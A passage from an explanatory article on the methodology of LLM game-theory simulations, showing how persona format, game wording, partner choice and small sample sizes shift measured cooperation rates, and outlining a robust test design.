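GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona and 23.0% with the list, a drop of 75.2 points (95% confidence interval: 62 to 88).

The payoffs show what happened in these games. If c is the share of choices that are cooperative and m is the share of rounds in which only one player cooperates, each player's average payoff per round is

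1 + 2c + m/2.

The fall in c alone would have lowered each GPT-5.2 agent's score by 1.50 points per round, and the actual drop was 1.48. So m hardly changed, and the agents mostly went from cooperating together to defecting together. Their average score fell from about 3 points per round to about 1.5.

The three versions don't use exactly the same words. The prose begins "You are a strategic participant", while the list consists of four commands, including "Stay strategic and competitive". The table contains the same four commands as the list, next to labels such as "Goal" and "Style". Apart from those labels, the list and the table differ only in layout, but GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time with the table, 74 points more than with the list.

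This persona was competitive, so the results don't show how much the format of a cooperative persona matters. The experiment also had no condition without a persona. If GPT-5.2 cooperated 60% of the time by default in this game, the prose version would seem to raise cooperation by 38 points and the list version to lower it by 37. Two researchers who each tested one version would then draw opposite conclusions about the same persona.

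### Describing the game differently

Ye and colleagues also kept the persona in prose and changed the description of the game, but not the payoff for each outcome. The canonical description uses the standard labels "cooperate" and "defect". The moralised one offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. The risk version calls cooperation safer but vulnerable, and defection riskier but potentially more rewarding. These are the changes in cooperation in percentage points, with changes in payoff earned in brackets.

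| | Canonical to moralised | Canonical to risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 (+0.42) | +4.7 (+0.11) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 (+0.03) | +3.3 (+0.09) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 (−0.19) | −7.5 (−0.14) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 (+0.03) | −6.7 (−0.12) |

Moral language clearly increased cooperation only for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's increase was statistically significant but tiny, and Gemini's changes could be due to chance. The way the prompt presented past rounds mattered even less. Switching between a table and a narrative, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points and had no significant effect on the other models.

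The results also contain a wording effect that the researchers didn't set out to measure. Moral language raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so the rate with the canonical description was at most 80.7%. In the persona test, however, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the same prose persona and payoffs. The difference may come from a sentence in the canonical description, "Your goal is to maximize your total points over all rounds", whereas the basic prompt asks for "a reasonable action". That sentence may have lowered cooperation by at least 17 points, a drop comparable to the gain from moral language.

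### Two papers on one experiment

Five months earlier, the same four researchers had reported gaps between prose and list of about 76, 77, 36 and 1 points for the same models in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). That paper argues for a standard of evidence and uses the experiment as an illustration, while the October paper is a longer empirical study. The two share the game, the persona, the models and the number of runs, so their close agreement is not an independent replication, and they should count as one piece of evidence.

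The two papers also report conflicting results from another simulation, which is a reason to want replications. The researchers had 100 GPT-5.2 agents post and reply on an invented social network, and measured how strongly agents with similar views clustered together. According to the May paper, showing each agent ten posts instead of five increased this clustering, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. The October paper reports the reverse. Both used 30 runs per condition, so results about which settings matter can differ even between fairly careful experiments by the same team.

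### When a change of story should matter

Changing the story can change behaviour even more than changing the format. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) compared cooperation rates when the story was a business meeting between chief executives and when it was a conversation between friends. They read the rates off charts published by Lorè and Heydari rather than running models themselves. The charts cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all long superseded, with 300 trials per condition.

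The table shows two of the four games. In the harmony game, cooperating pays more whatever the other player does.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: business | Prisoner's dilemma: friends | Harmony game: business | Harmony game: friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% | 86% | 100% |

Averaged over all the models and games, the friendly story raised cooperation by 44 points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 31 because they reduced every difference by 30% to be cautious. That 30% isn't an estimate of the error in reading the charts, so 44 is the better summary of the published results.

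A friendly story changes more than the wording of the game. The friends in it were aiming for a compromise, which is close to an instruction to cooperate. Even without that, an agent could reasonably give more weight to a friend's payoff than to a business rival's. Liberman, Samuels and Ross found a similar effect in people, who cooperated at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market.

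Ye and colleagues call a change "context-relevant" if it has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory. If a result depends on such a change, the researcher should say which conditions it applies to. If it depends on something irrelevant, such as bullet points, it partly reflects how the researcher built the experiment. On this view, the effect of a list on GPT-5.2 is a more serious problem than the effect of friendship on GPT-4, although GPT-4's cooperation changed by more. GPT-4o-mini kept a shared house liveable for a year but emptied a lake in a month, although the two tasks had the same mathematics. That difference falls somewhere in between, since people may also treat chores and harvests differently.

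Stability also doesn't guarantee good play. GPT-3.5 had the highest stability score of the three models, but it cooperated only 19% of the time in the business version of the harmony game, where defecting lost it points. A model can give the same answer to every version of a game because the payoffs have little effect on its choices.

### A corrected test of bluffing

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, tested how wording affects bluffing. Each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims either that number or a higher one (a bluff), and sets a threshold at which it will challenge the other player's claim. Each model played itself ten times with each of three descriptions of the game: a story, formal academic language, and a bare list of payoffs. The table shows how often players with a low number (3 or less) bluffed.

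| | Story | Formal | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

GPT-4o-mini bluffed about eight times as often without the story, but it isn't clear that the story caused the difference. Only the version with the story used the word "bluff" and gave an example of one. The other two showed the range of permitted claims each round, which may have drawn attention to the option of claiming more.

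Claude Haiku looks very stable in this test, but in Ye and colleagues' experiment it had the largest drop of any model when the persona was rewritten as a list. Stability under particular wording changes in a particular game therefore doesn't show that a model is insensitive to wording in general.

These bluffing rates correct an earlier version of the paper, which reported that neither model ever bluffed without the story. The analysis code had read the moves from a field that was empty for the reworded prompts and counted the missing data as zero.

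The same audit found an error that directly affects measures of cooperation. Each reply had a limit of 1,024 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2, a reasoning model, often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software counted each empty reply as a defection, and this happened in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves. With those moves included, cooperation across all the models seemed to decline to 76%. Among real answers, it stayed between 89% and 95%.

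A prompt that asks for longer reasoning could cause the same error and make agents look less cooperative when their responses were only cut off. Ye and colleagues' software also recorded a defection if it couldn't read an answer after one retry. Anyone who uses this rule should report how often it applied in each condition.

### How much models differ

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how much models can differ without a persona. They used GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 high-stakes scenarios structured as simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, two rival defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment.

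The score is how often a model playing itself makes the choice that gives the two sides the highest combined welfare, which in the prisoner's dilemma means cooperating. The table includes two other games. In chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and the worst result comes when neither does. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best for both but risky for a player whose partner might not join in.

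| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 89% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |

Across six games, 15 models missed the best choice 39% of the time. Cobben and colleagues say the biases behind these failures include sensitivity to the order of the options and to game-theoretic framing.

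The differences between models are too large to be noise. When the researchers ran subsets of the scenarios five times, the standard deviation of a model's prisoner's dilemma score was typically 8 points or less, excluding Grok, which its provider had withdrawn. But each model's level of cooperation varies between games. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in only 18% of the prisoner's dilemmas but had one of the two best scores in the stag hunt.

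These defaults limit what a prompt can do. A cooperative persona could raise Grok 4.1 Fast's score in the prisoner's dilemma by at most 98 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by at most 2. A researcher who tested only one model might therefore conclude that the persona has no effect (with Claude) or a very large one (with Grok), even if both models ended up cooperating equally often.

A newer version of a model can also behave differently from the one it replaces. GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.1 in the prisoner's dilemma but 24 points lower in the stag hunt. GPT-5.4 stopped early in a centipede game that GPT-5.1 had always continued. Sometimes nobody can repeat the original test because the model is no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o-mini after Pechon-Elkins and Chun had collected their data, and the providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew those models before Cobben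 and colleagues could test them again.

Differences between models remain when agents have personas. In 2026, researchers ran 160 sessions of Split or Steal in European Portuguese, of 15 rounds each. In the usual version of this game, two players share a prize if both choose "split", a player who steals from a splitter takes everything, and both get nothing if both steal. Agents with various personas ran on four small open models, and their partner was always GPT-4.1 mini with the same prompt.

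Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 cooperated consistently at every temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 varied more. Agents with prosocial or principled personas cooperated most consistently, while those with analytical personas were more likely to exploit their partner.

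This is the expected order, but the details are uncertain. If the researchers divided the sessions evenly among four models and only those three kinds of persona, each combination had about 13 sessions, spread over three temperatures. Because GPT-4.1 mini was the only partner, the high rate of splitting may also depend on that model's tendency to split.

### The same prompt with a different partner

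To test the effect of the partner, Ye and colleagues had each model play against a copy of itself and against four scripts. One script always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one (tit-for-tat) cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The table shows how many percentage points a new persona format changed cooperation by, in either direction. The figures for scripts are averages over all four.

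| | Prose or list: scripts | Prose or list: copy | Prose or table: scripts | Prose or table: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Replacing the prose with a table changed cooperation by 59 points with scripted partners, about twice as much as the list did, but it seems harmless with copies of GPT-5.2.

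Against a script that always cooperates, an agent gets 3 points per round for cooperating and 5 for defecting. In the May paper, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round against this script with the table persona than with the prose persona, which is the largest possible difference. It must therefore have cooperated in essentially every round with the prose persona and defected in essentially every round with the table persona. Yet two agents with the table persona cooperated with each other about 97% of the time. Someone who tested this persona only against copies of itself would conclude that it was cooperative and miss that it exploits a partner that never retaliates.

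Ye and colleagues describe the larger effects between copies as amplification through interaction. This is plausible, because one agent's defection can provoke another, so a small initial difference can grow. But one weakness of the comparison is that the averages for scripted partners include one that always defects. Any sensible agent will soon defect against it too, whatever the format of its persona, which makes the average effect smaller.

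The prompt also changed with the partner. Agents playing a script were told that their opponent followed "a fixed external policy", while those playing a copy were told that it was another model "with the same prompt framing". An agent told this may expect its partner to make the same choice, which is a reason to cooperate. First-round choices could help separate these explanations, since the players haven't yet reacted to each other. If the formats already differ more in that round when copies play each other than when agents play a script, the description of the partner is the likely cause.

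Whatever the cause, success among copies says little about success with other partners, as the mixed groups in the fishing game also showed.

### What a few runs can show

Several experiments on shared resources used only three or five runs per condition. Even if every run in a condition succeeds, the true success rate could be far below 100%.

Suppose an agent reaches agreement with probability p in each negotiation. The chance of n agreements in a row is pⁿ. The standard exact 95% interval excludes a value of p if it would produce a result this good less than 2.5% of the time. The lowest rate compatible with n agreements in n negotiations is therefore

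p = 0.025^(1/n).

| Agreements | Lowest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 29% |
| 5 out of 5 | 48% |
| 10 out of 10 | 69% |
| 30 out of 30 | 88% |
| 100 out of 100 | 96% |

An agent that reaches agreement in ten negotiations out of ten could still fail nearly a third of the time. It would take 36 agreements in a row to show that its agreement rate is above 90%.

Comparing two prompts takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. For a good chance (80%) of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

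7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. A rise from 50% to 90% needs about 17 runs per condition, a rise from 50% to 70% needs about 90, and a rise from 50% to 60% needs about 385. Small experiments can therefore find very large effects but will usually miss moderate ones. When they do report a moderate effect, it is often an overestimate, since only an unusually large difference would have reached significance.

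The formula assumes independent runs, but moves within a game aren't independent. In the bluffing test, about 100 decisions per condition came from ten games. An early bluff could affect the rest of a game, so the evidence is weaker than 100 separate games would provide.

More runs also can't make up for testing only one wording. Suppose the true effect of a prompt varies between wordings with a standard deviation of σ, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of s. With k wordings and n runs of each, the standard error of the average effect is

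√(σ²/k + s²/(kn)).

If the standard deviation is 20 points between wordings (σ) and 40 points between runs of the same wording (s), thirty runs of one wording give an error of about 21 points. Three runs of each of ten wordings give an error of about 10 points. Repeating a single wording doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of wording, so even a million runs of it would leave an error of about 20 points.

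### A sound test

A sound test starts with a specific claim, such as "a cooperative persona raises the agreement rate in a price negotiation". Ye and colleagues recommend writing down the claim, the variations and the standard for success before seeing any results. Otherwise, a researcher can easily dismiss a wording as a bad one because it gave an unwelcome result.

The test needs a neutral control, preferably two: one with no persona and one with a neutral persona of similar length. Neutral text can have effects of its own, as the neutral relationships in the fishing game did. The difference between the two controls would show how much adding any persona changes the results.

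It also needs several paraphrases of every prompt, including the controls, in more than one format. Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games, which used ten neutral wordings of the task, are a good example. The paraphrases should keep any instruction about the outcome constant. If one version is "be warm" and another is "be warm and make sure you reach a deal", the comparison no longer tests wording alone.

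The models should come from different developers, and each agent should also negotiate with partners other than copies of itself. A useful set of partners is a copy with the same persona, an agent with no persona, and a scripted hard bargainer that makes the same offers to every agent.

An invented design shows the scale of such a test. It has three conditions (cooperative persona, neutral persona and no persona), five wordings of each, four models, three partners and 20 runs of every combination:

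3 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 3,600 negotiations.

This gives 100 negotiations per condition for each pairing of model and partner. If the wordings have similar effects, this sample is large enough to detect a rise in the agreement rate from 50% to 70%, but not a rise from 50% to 60%.

The researcher should report the effect for every model and partner, and the range across wordings, as well as the overall average. An average rise of 15 points could mean about 15 on every model, or 60 on one of four models and none on the others. The researcher should also report the agent's own gain and list failed or unreadable replies in a separate column.

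Ye and colleagues sort claims into four groups, which would apply here as follows:

- Robust: the persona raises the agreement rate by the required amount in every condition tested.
- Scope-limited: it does so only in some meaningful conditions, such as with partners that are also willing to compromise.
- Implementation-sensitive: the result depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as bullet points.
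- Inconclusive: there are too few runs or variations to tell.

They class GPT-5.2's apparently stable cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as implementation-sensitive.

A test of this size needn't be expensive. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran 1,855 games in February 2026 and report a total cost of about $80. At that rate, 3,600 negotiations would cost around $155, though longer conversations or stronger models would raise the price. Most of the work is in writing the prompts, scripts and scoring rules, which the agent's owner can reuse whenever the developer replaces the model.
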